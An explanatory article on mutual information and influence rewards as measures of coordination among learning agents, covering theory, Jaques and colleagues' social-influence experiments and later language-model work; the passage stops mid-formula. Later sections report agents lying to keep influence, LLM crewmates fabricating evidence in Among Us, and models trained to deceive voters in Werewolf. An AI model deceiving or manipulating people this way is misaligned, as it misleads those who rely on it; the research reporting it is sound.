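# Mutual information between agents' actions as a sign of coordination

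## What mutual information between actions measures

Mutual information measures statistical dependence as the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers who study groups of learning agents compute it between two agents' actions, usually to see whether the agents have learned to act together. Some also train agents to raise it because they expect agents who can predict one another to coordinate more easily. Others train agents to lower it, since a team whose members rely heavily on one another may fail when one breaks down or an unfamiliar agent replaces it. Below, "dependence" means any statistical relation between two agents' actions, and "correlation" means only a linear one.

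An agent here is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the agent's reward, a number received after each step that measures how well things are going. When several agents share an environment, theorists model it as a Markov game, in which the current state and everyone's actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020) study the fully cooperative version in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All agents in this version receive the same reward, and the goal is to maximize the expected total over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

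### Coordination and cooperation

Interpreting dependence between agents' actions requires distinguishing coordination from cooperation, though everyday speech hardly separates them. Coordination means that agents' actions fit together, whatever the purpose and whoever benefits. Cooperation is coordination that improves the outcome for some group, which in this section is the agents themselves. A burglar and a lookout coordinate, and they also cooperate with each other because coordinating benefits them both, even though it harms the householder.

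Papers define cooperation and coordination in different ways. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues say that agents cooperate when they look for ways to make themselves jointly better off. The survey *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) quotes an older definition of coordination by Malone and colleagues, "managing dependencies between activities", which is neutral about purpose. It then adopts its own definition, in which agents make decisions for the sake of the whole system's performance. That second definition is reasonable for engineers who want the system to work, but it is awkward here because it makes good performance part of what coordination means, and this section has to leave open whether dependence goes along with good performance.

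The neutral sense of coordination is useful for describing the three kinds of multi-agent failure in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where everyone else wants them to compete. A measure of how closely actions fit together might detect miscoordination, but collusion is a problem because the actions fit together very well.

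### Entropy and mutual information

The definitions go back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. Take a variable $X$, such as an agent's next action, with probability $p(x)$ for each possible value $x$. Its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is the uncertainty in the variable, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely actions has 2, and an agent that always does the same thing has none. If a second variable $Y$ has some relation to $X$, then learning $X$ leaves less uncertainty about $Y$ than there was before. What remains, on average, is the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, and mutual information is the part that went away:

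$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The second form compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. It is also symmetric, so if one agent leads and another follows, $I(X;Y)$ is the same whichever one leads.

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or their own right. If both step left, or both step right, they pass. If one steps left and the other right, they end up face to face. Let each choose left half the time, and let their choices match 90% of the time. Before anyone moves, the second walker's choice is a fair coin, with an entropy of 1 bit. Once the first walker's choice is known, the second's is a 90/10 bet, whose entropy is

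$$H(0.9) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. It is this low, even though the pair match nine times in ten, because they would match half the time by chance and because occasional mismatches make each agent's action much less predictable from the other's. The same calculation gives the capacity of a noisy communication line that flips one binary digit in ten. Tulsiani (2025) includes it as an exercise in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*.

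### How it differs from correlation

To compute a correlation for the walkers one has to turn their choices into numbers, say −1 for left and +1 for right. The two measures then run as follows:

| Choices match | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | +1 | 1 bit |
| 90% | +0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| Never | −1 | 1 bit |

Unlike correlation, mutual information has no sign. Walkers who never match always block each other, yet their mutual information is the full 1 bit, the same as for walkers who always pass, because in both cases each walker's action is perfectly predictable from the other's. Mutual information doesn't measure whether that predictability helps anyone. In other tasks, the low rows of the table would be the good ones. For example, two searchers with two rooms to search should never match.

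Mutual information depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on their labels. This is useful because many agents choose among actions like "north", "halt" and "pick up the plate", which have no natural order, so any correlation between them depends on an arbitrary numbering. Mutual information also detects nonlinear relations. For example, one car might steer left, straight or right with equal probability, while a second car brakes whenever the first one turns. If steering is coded as −1, 0 and +1 and braking as 0 or 1, their correlation is zero because the left and right turns cancel. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the entire entropy of the second car's behaviour.

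Useful arrangements can score low on either measure. One of Tulsiani's examples has two binary variables, at least one of which is always 1, with the three permitted combinations equally likely. The variables could represent two guards who never both leave the gate, where 1 means a guard is present. Even though the guards always follow this rule, the mutual information is only about a quarter of a bit.

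### The ceiling set by entropy

Since $H(Y|X)$ cannot be negative, $I(X;Y)$ cannot exceed $H(Y)$, and by symmetry it cannot exceed $H(X)$ either:

$$I(X;Y) \le \min\big(H(X),\,H(Y)\big).$$

If an agent has five possible actions, the mutual information between its action and another agent's is at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, and it can reach that maximum only if the agent uses all five equally often. The more predictable an agent's action is by itself, the less its partner's action can reveal about it.

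Mutual information can be low even when agents coordinate perfectly by following a convention, where several joint ways of acting would each work as long as everyone adopts the same one. In the corridor problem, two walkers who always keep left never collide. But their choices have no entropy, so the mutual information between them is zero, the same as for two strangers tossing separate coins. If they keep left 99% of the time and switch to the right together the other 1%, they still coordinate perfectly, but the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. A low value may therefore mean that agents ignore each other, or that they follow a convention so consistently that their actions hardly vary.

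Dividing by the entropies helps with part of this. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalised version,

$$\frac{I(A_i;A_j)}{\sqrt{H(A_i)\,H(A_j)}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1, and which they average over all pairs when there are more than two agents. The walkers who switch sides together on 1% of occasions now score 1. Those who never switch get zero divided by zero, so the normalised measure has nothing to report about the pair with the firmest convention of all.

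### Knowing the state

Agents in the same place react to the same things, and this alone can make their actions dependent. Conditional mutual information takes a third variable $Z$ out of the reckoning:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z).$$

Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, measures how much information $Y$ provides about $X$ once $Z$ is known. For agents, the natural choice of $Z$ is the state of the environment, $S$.

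Put an arrow on the corridor wall that lights up left or right at random, and let each walker obey it 90% of the time, making their mistakes separately. They now match whenever both obey or both disobey, which happens $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. Anyone who records the steps and overlooks the arrow will find 0.32 bits of mutual information. Anyone who takes account of the arrow will find none, because once the arrow is known, one walker's step says nothing more about the other's. The general rule is that if each agent sees the state and randomises separately, then

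$$p(a_1,a_2|s) = p(a_1|s)\,p(a_2|s),$$

so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 in every state and $I(A_1;A_2|S) = 0$. It makes no difference how well the agents were trained or how brilliantly they play as a team.

Their unconditional mutual information can still be positive, within limits. Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *Two Agents Acting as One*, derive the limit from the data-processing inequality, a theorem to the effect that information passed along a chain can only shrink:

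$$I(A_1;A_2) \le \min\big(I(S;A_1),\,I(S;A_2)\big).$$

When two agents act separately, the mutual information between their actions cannot exceed the mutual information between either agent's action and the state. In the corridor example, each walker's step carries 0.53 bits of information about the arrow, and the two walkers' steps share 0.32 bits, which is within this limit.

Kim and colleagues set out to maximise the mutual information between agents' policies in each state. They point out that with ordinary separate policies this term is zero whatever the agents learn, so maximising it achieves nothing. They therefore feed all the agents a common random number as an extra input. To an observer who cannot see the number, the agents' actions then depend on each other even when the state is known. Communication would also create this dependence, as would a single controller that picks both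 actions together, or memories of a shared past that the current state does not contain. The mutual information alone does not identify which of these caused the dependence.

Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Tulsiani's example is two independent fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. The coins share no information, but given the third variable, each determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit, the largest value possible. Conditioning on whether two independent random walkers collided makes their steps dependent in the same way. The analyst should therefore condition on the state the agents saw before they acted, because conditioning on a later state that their actions helped bring about can make independent agents look coordinated.

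### Early work with robots and simulated agents

The idea of treating this quantity as coordination comes from robotics and artificial life. Sperati, Trianni and Nolfi (2008), in *Evolving coordinated group behaviours through maximisation of mean mutual information*, wanted to spare designers from inventing a new score for every task a robot swarm might perform. They used a simple evolutionary process to select the controllers of three robots, and the only criterion was an estimate of the mutual information between the robots' motor states. The robots evolved coordinated behaviour even though nobody had specified a task. This is good evidence that selecting for dependence produces joint patterns of movement, but it doesn't show whether those patterns would be useful for a particular task.

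Harder and colleagues called $I(A_1;A_2)$ the coordination of two agents and $I(A_1;A_2|S)$ their intrinsic coordination, which is zero if the agents have separate controllers. They studied a small grid where two agents had to occupy two adjacent cells in the centre, in either order, as quickly as possible. Each agent could move in one of four directions or halt, and the agents blocked each other if both tried to enter the same cell. The researchers computed the best behaviour for a pair of separate controllers and for one shared controller that chose both moves, while varying how much information about the state the controllers could use.

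With ample information, the shared controller did no better than the separate ones, and its intrinsic coordination almost disappeared. It did better only when information was scarce, and its dependence rose in that condition. On a grid six cells long and one cell wide, dependence reached its maximum of 1 bit, with the two agents always moving in opposite directions. The effect also varied with space. Coordination was about 1.54 bits higher with scarce than with ample information on a 4 × 5 grid, but only about 0.05 bits higher on a 6 × 7 grid, where two agents seldom get in each other's way. In this setting, dependence made up for not knowing where things were, and it was weakest in the pairs that performed best. This is only one grid task, but the result is evidence against treating high dependence by itself as a sign of a good team.

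Polani later helped apply the measure to people. Trendafilov, Maye and colleagues (2015), in *Mutual Information as a Measure of Coordination in Collaborative Interaction*, had two players tilt a labyrinth game to steer a ball past the holes. Each player controlled one axis, and the researchers recorded the force in the players' fingers. They coded each player's switches in force as a yes-or-no variable, which caps the measure at 1 bit, and found 0.42 bits between the partners in one trial. When they paired one player's data with an artificial wave of similar frequency, they still got 0.27 bits, so more than half of the apparent coordination was there without a partner. Over 60 trials, one pair's score rose from about 0.40 to 0.45 bits, which the researchers read as a sign of learning. They also warn that tight coupling can go with poor results. In a related game where partners hunted for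 targets, a smooth joint search could be slow, and players who jumped about with less apparent coordination could score higher.

### A measurement, a term in the loss, a reward

Current research on learning agents uses mutual information in three ways, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most modest use of mutual information is to measure agents' behaviour after training. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 37 standard cooperative scenarios, including simulated kitchens, combat games and the card game Hanabi. They then estimated the mutual information between two agents' simultaneous actions, given what both were observing. Estimates from finite data tend to be above zero even when agents act independently. For example, an estimate based on simple counts of 200 joint moves by two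 independent agents with five actions each would average about 0.06 bits. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recomputed the estimate, and counted dependence as present only where the original estimate was higher than the average of the shuffled ones. They found dependence in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

That count is probably too high, because noise alone will exceed its own average about half the time, and a scenario passed if any agent under any of the training methods passed. Some of the policies also had no memory and acted on the current observation alone. Since the agents randomise separately, the true value for these policies, given both observations, is exactly zero. A positive result must therefore come either from the policies with memory or from errors in the estimate. Shuffling may not reveal all such errors, since it also breaks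 the link between an agent's actions and what that agent saw. Tessera and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostic tools, advise caution over borderline cases, and note that statistical dependence is not causation.

Urgun and Gungor also measure after training, but they use the result to guide later training. In their system, a language model writes reward programs for agents in Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. They train a new team with each program and choose the best program only by its team's success at the task. The language model also gets the normalised mutual information as a hint for writing its next program. They report stronger dependence between the agents' choices in the layouts that demand the most coordination. But their formula does not condition on the state, so some of that dependence may come from both cooks reacting to the same kitchen.

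A second use makes mutual information part of what training optimises. Kim and colleagues add it to the ordinary goal of collecting reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t + \alpha\sum_{(i,j)} I_{ij}(s_t)\Big)\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps, $I_{ij}(s_t)$ is the mutual information between the policies of agents $i$ and $j$ in the current state, and $\alpha$ weights dependence relative to success at the task. Training pushes dependence up if $\alpha$ is positive and down if it is negative. Nobody can compute $I_{ij}$ exactly for large neural networks, so these methods train an additional network to estimate or bound it. Because a positive $\alpha$ rewards dependence directly, a high $I_{ij}$ after training is not independent evidence that coordination was useful for the task.

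The remaining use of mutual information is as a reward that an agent receives during play for the effects of its actions. The best-known version is the influence reward, which an agent receives when its action changes what another agent is likely to do. The agent has to discover by trial and error which of its actions influence the others, and it is rewarded whether or not that influence benefits them.

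## Rewarding agents for influencing each other

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the best-known case that dependence between agents' actions promotes cooperation. They studied social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Agents that learn only from their own rewards usually end up acting selfishly. Earlier researchers addressed this by letting agents see one another's rewards, which is a strong assumption for agents that train separately. Jaques and colleagues wanted a method that would work when agents could see each other's actions but not each other's rewards.

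Their answer was a bonus for having an effect on others. At each step agent $k$ receives

$$r_t^k = \alpha e_t^k + \beta c_t^k,$$

where $e$ is the ordinary reward from the environment, $c$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. Although $c$ takes no account of anyone's welfare, Jaques and colleagues expected it to help, for two reasons. They supposed that agents whose actions carry information about one another will coordinate better. They also thought learning would become less erratic, because an agent that takes account of what another has just done faces less unexplained variation in its own results.

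### From counterfactual actions to mutual information

Take two agents, $k$ and $j$, and let $j$ see $k$'s action before choosing its own. The policy of $j$ then gives a probability $p(a^j|a^k,s^j)$ for each of its actions, where $s^j$ stands for what $j$ sees and remembers. Once $k$ has acted, the training program substitutes other actions that $k$ might have taken and computes what $j$ would probably have done in each case. It averages the results, weighting each action by how likely $k$ was to choose it:

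$$p(a^j|s^j) = \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j|\tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k|s^j).$$

This average is the best prediction of $j$'s behaviour for someone who does not know what $k$ did. The influence of $k$'s actual action is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

$$c^k = \sum_{a^j} p(a^j|a^k,s^j)\,\log_2\frac{p(a^j|a^k,s^j)}{p(a^j|s^j)}.$$

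With more than two agents, the bonus is the sum of these terms over all the agents that $k$ might influence.

Suppose that $k$ can see an orchard and that $j$, who is cleaning a river, cannot. On 20% of steps $k$ walks towards the orchard, and on the rest it stands still. When $k$ walks, $j$ leaves for the orchard with probability 0.9, and when $k$ stands still, with probability 0.1. Averaged over $k$'s actions, $j$ leaves with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. For walking, $k$ therefore earns

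$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.26} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.74} \approx 1.32 \text{ bits}.$$

When $k$ stands still, it receives a bonus of only about 0.12 bits, since $j$ was likely to go on cleaning anyway. The average bonus is $0.2 \times 1.32 + 0.8 \times 0.12 \approx 0.36$ bits, which equals the mutual information between the two actions. Knowing $k$'s action reduces the uncertainty about $j$'s action from 0.83 bits to 0.47.

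The equality holds in general. Multiplying each bonus by the probability of the action that earned it and adding up gives

$$\sum_{a^k} p(a^k|s)\,c^k = \sum_{a^k,a^j} p(a^k,a^j|s)\,\log_2\frac{p(a^j|a^k,s)}{p(a^j|s)} = I(A^k;A^j|S).$$

This quantity can be positive even though the agents have separate policies, because $j$ sees $k$'s action and may respond to it. The calculation changes $k$'s action while holding everything else fixed, so two agents get no reward for merely reacting to the same surroundings.

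If $k$ in the example walked on half of all steps and $j$ went on responding as before, either action would earn 0.53 bits, so the bonus on its own rewards an agent for varying its behaviour. Like mutual information, the influence reward also doesn't distinguish between opposite responses. If $j$ instead left when $k$ stood still and cleaned when $k$ walked, every bonus would be the same.

Jaques and colleagues reward the effect of each action, because this makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions mattered. They caution that whether training raises mutual information depends on how the learning goes. They also tried other measures of distance between the two distributions. The best Cleanup runs in their first experiment used one of these, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its average is not the mutual information, so the proof does not strictly cover those runs.

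### Three experiments in two games

Both test games put five agents on a grid, and each agent sees only part of it. An apple is worth 1 point. An agent can give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans, so each does best if the others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents strip too quickly does not recover. In both games, a higher total score for the five agents is therefore fair evidence that they have learned to cooperate.

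The baseline was A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Each experiment had a second control, with nearly the same network as the influence agents but no bonus, to separate the effect of the bonus from that of extra information or network components. Jaques and colleagues used random search to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, and searched equally for the baselines over the settings they shared. They reported the best setting for each method over five random seeds, or runs from different random starting points.

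In the first experiment, the agents could see each other's actions. Some were influencers, who acted first and earned the bonus. The program computed the bonus by reading the other agents' policies directly. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting also gave the other agents a bonus for being influenced.

The second experiment added a message channel. At every step each agent sent one symbol from a small set, and the others received it on the next step. The bonus trained only the choice of symbols, while the environment's reward alone trained each agent's policy for moving and picking.

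In the third experiment, no agent had access to another's policy. Each agent trained an internal model to predict what the others would do next, and used it to estimate how they would have reacted had the agent acted differently. Because these predictions are less accurate for agents out of sight, an agent earned the bonus only for influencing those it could see.

The total rewards at the end of training, beside those of an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues that penalises unequal rewards, were as follows:

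| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All six influence results beat the baseline, by about a fifth to more than fourfold. The learning curves also ended above those of the matching controls without the bonus, which is better evidence that the bonus itself made the difference. Only three of the six results are higher than those of the earlier method, inequity aversion, and no version of the influence reward beats it in both games. But the influence reward, unlike inequity aversion, doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards.

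The total reward can be misleading in Harvest. If one agent never learns to pick apples, the others have less competition, the trees recover, and the total goes up. Jaques and colleagues followed earlier practice and dropped the random seeds in which this happened. The influence agents stayed ahead when the researchers multiplied the totals by an index of equality, and also when they averaged over the five best hyperparameter settings instead of using only the best one. They also trained comparison agents directly on the whole group's reward. This raised the total, but in Cleanup every solution worth more than 20 points left at least one agent with zero or negative reward.

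Recordings of the first experiment suggest how a bonus for influence could lead to cooperation. In one high-scoring Cleanup run, the single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered about. Agents who could not see the orchard could therefore infer from its movement that apples had appeared, and an agent at the river could go on cleaning while the influencer stood still. The influencer had developed a signal without a message channel. The signal was reliable at least partly because the environment also rewarded the influencer for collecting apples. The influence bonus encouraged it to move in ways other agents could read, but would not by itself have tied those movements to apples.

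In a simpler test, one agent was trapped in a box and another could either free it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. The influence agent opened the box in 88% of episodes, while an ordinary A3C agent never did. This confirms that the bonus can produce helpful behaviour with no other incentive for it. But freeing the trapped agent was also the most obvious way to affect it. If the only available action were to lock a free agent in, doing so would also change that agent's behaviour and could earn the same kind of bonus.

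### Messages that a listener may ignore

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the task and the weight of the bonus. They still think influence is arguably necessary for coordination, and give the example of two agents handling an object together. Their claim is plausible when partners must continually adjust to each other, but it does not hold for conventions such as pedestrians always keeping left, where neither person influences the other's next step.

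They argue that the message channel removes the danger. Nothing compels a listener to respond to a message, and the listener learns how to act only from the environment's reward. If responding to messages did not increase that reward, the listener would learn to ignore them. A message can therefore influence the listener only if it contains something useful to it.

This is nearly right for a listener that has finished learning and faces a speaker with fixed habits, but the message need only be useful on average. Suppose apples are equally likely to be in either of two orchards, and a speaker names the right one 80% of the time and lies the other 20%, when it wants the apples for itself. A listener who always believes the speaker finds apples 80% of the time, against 50% by guessing, so it should keep believing. If the speaker names each orchard equally often, its influence is one bit per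 message, the same as an honest speaker's. The influence reward gives the speaker no reason to stop lying until the lies are so common that the listener does better by guessing.

A message can help the listener and still hurt the group. In Harvest, a message that leads an agent to the last apples in a patch helps that agent but harms the other four. The argument rules out messages that are worthless to the listener, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

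The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Across 100 combinations of hyperparameters and seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more individual reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the claim that listeners received useful information, but it could also arise because agents in well-tuned runs learn both to use messages and to find apples. In the best Cleanup setting, the speaker's message policy received only the bonus for influence and no reward from the environment ($\alpha = 0$). The speaker therefore had no incentive to lie about the apples, so this setting did not test the hardest case for the argument, in which a speaker gains by lying. Jaques and colleagues also point out that their agents met repeatedly, so an unreliable speaker would lose its influence over time, and that one-off encounters may not offer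 this protection.

### Influence that counts who benefits

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, think the Kullback–Leibler divergence has limited use for encouraging cooperation, because it measures how much another agent's behaviour changes but not whether the change makes anyone better off. The orchard example supports their objection, since $k$ earned the same bonus for opposite responses by $j$. In Jaques and colleagues' full reward, the environment's term favours influence that benefits the influencer, but no term favours influence that benefits the agent being influenced.

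Their alternative keeps the counterfactual average and applies it to expected rewards instead of action probabilities. Let $Q_j(s,\mathbf{a})$ be the total future reward that agent $j$ can expect after the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. The value influence of agent $i$ on $j$ is

$$VI_{i|j} = Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a^i}\big[Q_j(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},\tilde a^i))\big],$$

where the second term averages over the actions $i$ might have taken while everyone else's stay fixed. It is positive if $i$'s action left $j$ better off than $i$'s usual behaviour would have, and negative if it left $j$ worse off.

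Zhou and colleagues' new agent, the Reciprocator, keeps a running balance $B$ with each other agent. It adds the other's value influence on it and subtracts its own value influence on the other. Its bonus at each step is the existing balance multiplied by its current value influence on the other agent. If the balance is +2, an action that raises the other's expected reward by 0.5 gives a bonus of 1, and an action that lowers it by 0.5 gives a bonus of −1. If the balance is −2, the signs reverse, and the Reciprocator gains by doing harm. This is a form of tit for tat that a learning agent can apply without anyone labelling actions as kind or unkind.

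They tested it first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where steady mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and steady mutual defection gives −2. Two ordinary learners ended at −1.98 each, and two Reciprocators at −1.06. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the scores were −1.03 and −1.06, so the Reciprocator got a purely selfish partner to cooperate without exploiting it. MFOS, a more elaborate method that trains over many repeated matches against the same opponent, exploited the ordinary learner, scoring −0.65 to the learner's −1.88.

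In the second game, Coins, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Two Reciprocators learned to collect mainly coins of their own colour and earned about 8 points per 32 steps. An earlier method that models how its opponent learns earned about 2 points, according to its developers.

Value influence shares a weakness with the original reward. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that as the partner settled into a predictable policy, its actions no longer differed from the counterfactual average, and its measured influence dropped to zero. The reciprocal bonus faded, the Reciprocator went back to exploiting its partner, and the partner's retaliation started the cycle again. Reliable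 cooperation therefore doesn't count as influence, just as a firm convention adds nothing to mutual information.

The Reciprocator also needs access to other agents' rewards, which the influence reward was meant to avoid, and Zhou and colleagues set the balance between its two kinds of reward by hand. They tested only two-player games. Their objection about what the formula measures is convincing, but they did not run the influence reward as a baseline, so their experiments do not show how it compares with their own reward in practice.

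### Attempts to repeat the results

Developers including Jaques released open-source versions of Cleanup and Harvest so others could try the influence reward. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), Heemskerk combined influence-type rewards with curiosity, a bonus for encountering what an agent cannot yet predict. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that either kind of bonus changed the outcome under PPO, a newer learning method than A3C, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. This was a weak test, however, because Heemskerk did not tune the hyperparameters.

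In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) did tune them, separately for each method. They trained groups of five agents with PPO, gave every agent an influence reward computed with a learned model of the others, and compared the results with several alternatives. In Cleanup, the influence agents did only marginally better than plain PPO and about as well as agents with a curiosity bonus that didn't treat other agents specially. Agents that shared a network, or that took each other's rewards into account, did better. In Harvest, most methods performed about the same.

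If the curiosity bonus works equally well, the gain in Cleanup may come from exploring more and have little to do with other agents. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, while Jaques and colleagues, in the original first experiment, phased in the influence reward over between 20 million and 350 million steps. The later result is good evidence that the influence reward does not bring quick gains, but little evidence of its effect after long training.

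The instructions in timf34's copy of the open-source games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, include results only for untuned PPO. According to those instructions, A3C, the original learning method, "remains untested" there. Neither re-run used the original method at its original length. The evidence for the published gains therefore still comes mainly from the first team's five seeds per condition, and the independent evidence so far is less favourable.

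### Later uses, mostly with language models

Researchers have since applied the idea to other problems, and most of them tie influence to a specific goal. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity, so that agents reward peers for influencing them to discover unfamiliar states.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, rewarded influence to stop language models from leaving the work to a partner. Two copies of one model solve mathematics problems together. One plans, and the other carries out the steps. Under an existing training method called ReMA, the second copy often gave blank responses or repeated the plan, and its influence on what came next fell almost to zero. The researchers found that part of the cause was a term in the training objective that favoured conversations with fewer turns. They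 removed it and added a bonus for influence, which they measured by hiding a step from the model and computing how much the probability of the next step changed. They averaged this over steps that expressed similar ideas, so that chance differences in wording would have little effect.

A third change added a reward for knowing when to discard earlier work and start again. With all three changes, the pair averaged 58.4% over seven benchmarks using a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single model with ordinary training. Leaving out only the influence bonus lowered the score from 52.3% to 45.3% on OlympiadBench and from 20% to 13.3% on AIME 2024, though the AIME difference is only two of 30 problems. The experiment provides little evidence about whether influence can make selfish agents cooperate, because the models were both meant to reach the same correct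 answer and the bonus solved a problem of idleness.

In *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates must work out which player is secretly killing them, agents have opposed interests. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded crewmates for what they said in the discussions before each vote. After every message, each living crewmate was queried about whom it would vote for, and the speaker's reward was the change in the sum of the probabilities they gave to the true impostor. A message that moved three crewmates from 0.25 to 0.5 would earn 0.75, and one that moved them as far the other way would earn −0.75. The original influence reward, by contrast, could not be negative. Impostors trained on the same quantity with the sign reversed.

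The crewmates won twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from training them to identify the impostor from what they had seen and heard, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. An influential message evidently need not be true, which bears on the argument that influential messages must be informative. Crewmates often made up whatever evidence was most convincing to get the right player voted out. These lies helped the listeners, who also wanted the impostor gone. Impostors learned to imitate the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse others, and crewmates who had not witnessed a killing sometimes believed them.

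Early in the work, Sarkar and colleagues also found that crewmates could win almost every game without sending any messages. The crewmates all learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This convention failed as soon as an impostor knew about it or one crewmate did not follow it. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training.

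Trainers know the correct answer in *Among Us*, and they also know the answers to the questions in *MAPoRL* (2025), which trains language models to discuss a problem and revise their answers. In *MAPoRL*, an agent's incentive depends on how the majority's answer changes after the agent gives its own, and one of the weights applies specifically to persuading others of a correct answer. Trainers can direct influence this way when they can check the answer. In Cleanup or Harvest, they would need another standard for good influence.

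In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to influence others by deceiving them. In One Night Werewolf, a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. They rewarded the Minion when the other players' votes gathered on an innocent player it had chosen. Over training, the share of votes that went to the chosen target rose by 2 to 29 points, depending on the model. The werewolf's side won more often with every model, by up to 48 points. The listeners were fixed models that did not learn during or between games, so they could not discover that the Minion was unreliable. Jaques and colleagues' argument depends on listeners being able to discover this.

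The same researchers also tested influence on the honest side of Werewolf, using instructions without further training. When they told one small model to plan how to influence the other players, its side's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to work out the hidden roles, the rate rose to 34%. The other four models gained from the first instruction alone, one by 9 points and the rest by 2 or 2.5. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest that persuasion helps only when the speaker has a good idea of who is guilty, and that otherwise it can lead the group to suspect the wrong player.

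## Training agents to raise an estimate of mutual information

With the influence reward, an agent must find out by trial and error which of its actions affect others. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, tried a more direct method. They trained a neural network to estimate how strongly an agent's behaviour and its neighbours' behaviour depend on each other, then adjusted the agent's policy by gradient steps to raise the estimate. Their hypothesis that "highly correlated actions are a feature of cooperative systems" is the plainest version of the view that dependence marks cooperation. By "correlated" they mean dependent in any way.

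### A product for measuring, a sum for training

Cuervo and Alzate define cooperation as a property of coordinated actions that makes the whole system perform better, so the group in question is all the agents in the system. They measure it with an index,

$$\psi = \rho \cdot J,$$

where $\rho$ is any non-negative measure of dependence between the agents' actions and $J$ is the performance of the system. Independent actions score zero however well the group does. That is sensible for ten people who fish in ten separate lakes. It is less sensible for ten people who share one lake and always take exactly the agreed quota, since a firm convention like theirs has no mutual information. The definition also requires coordination to cause the good performance, whereas $\psi$ is high whenever the two occur together.

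The training objective for agent $i$ is a sum:

$$\max_\theta\Big[c_1 V(s_0,\pi_\theta) + c_2\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho(a,a^{(-i)})\Big].$$

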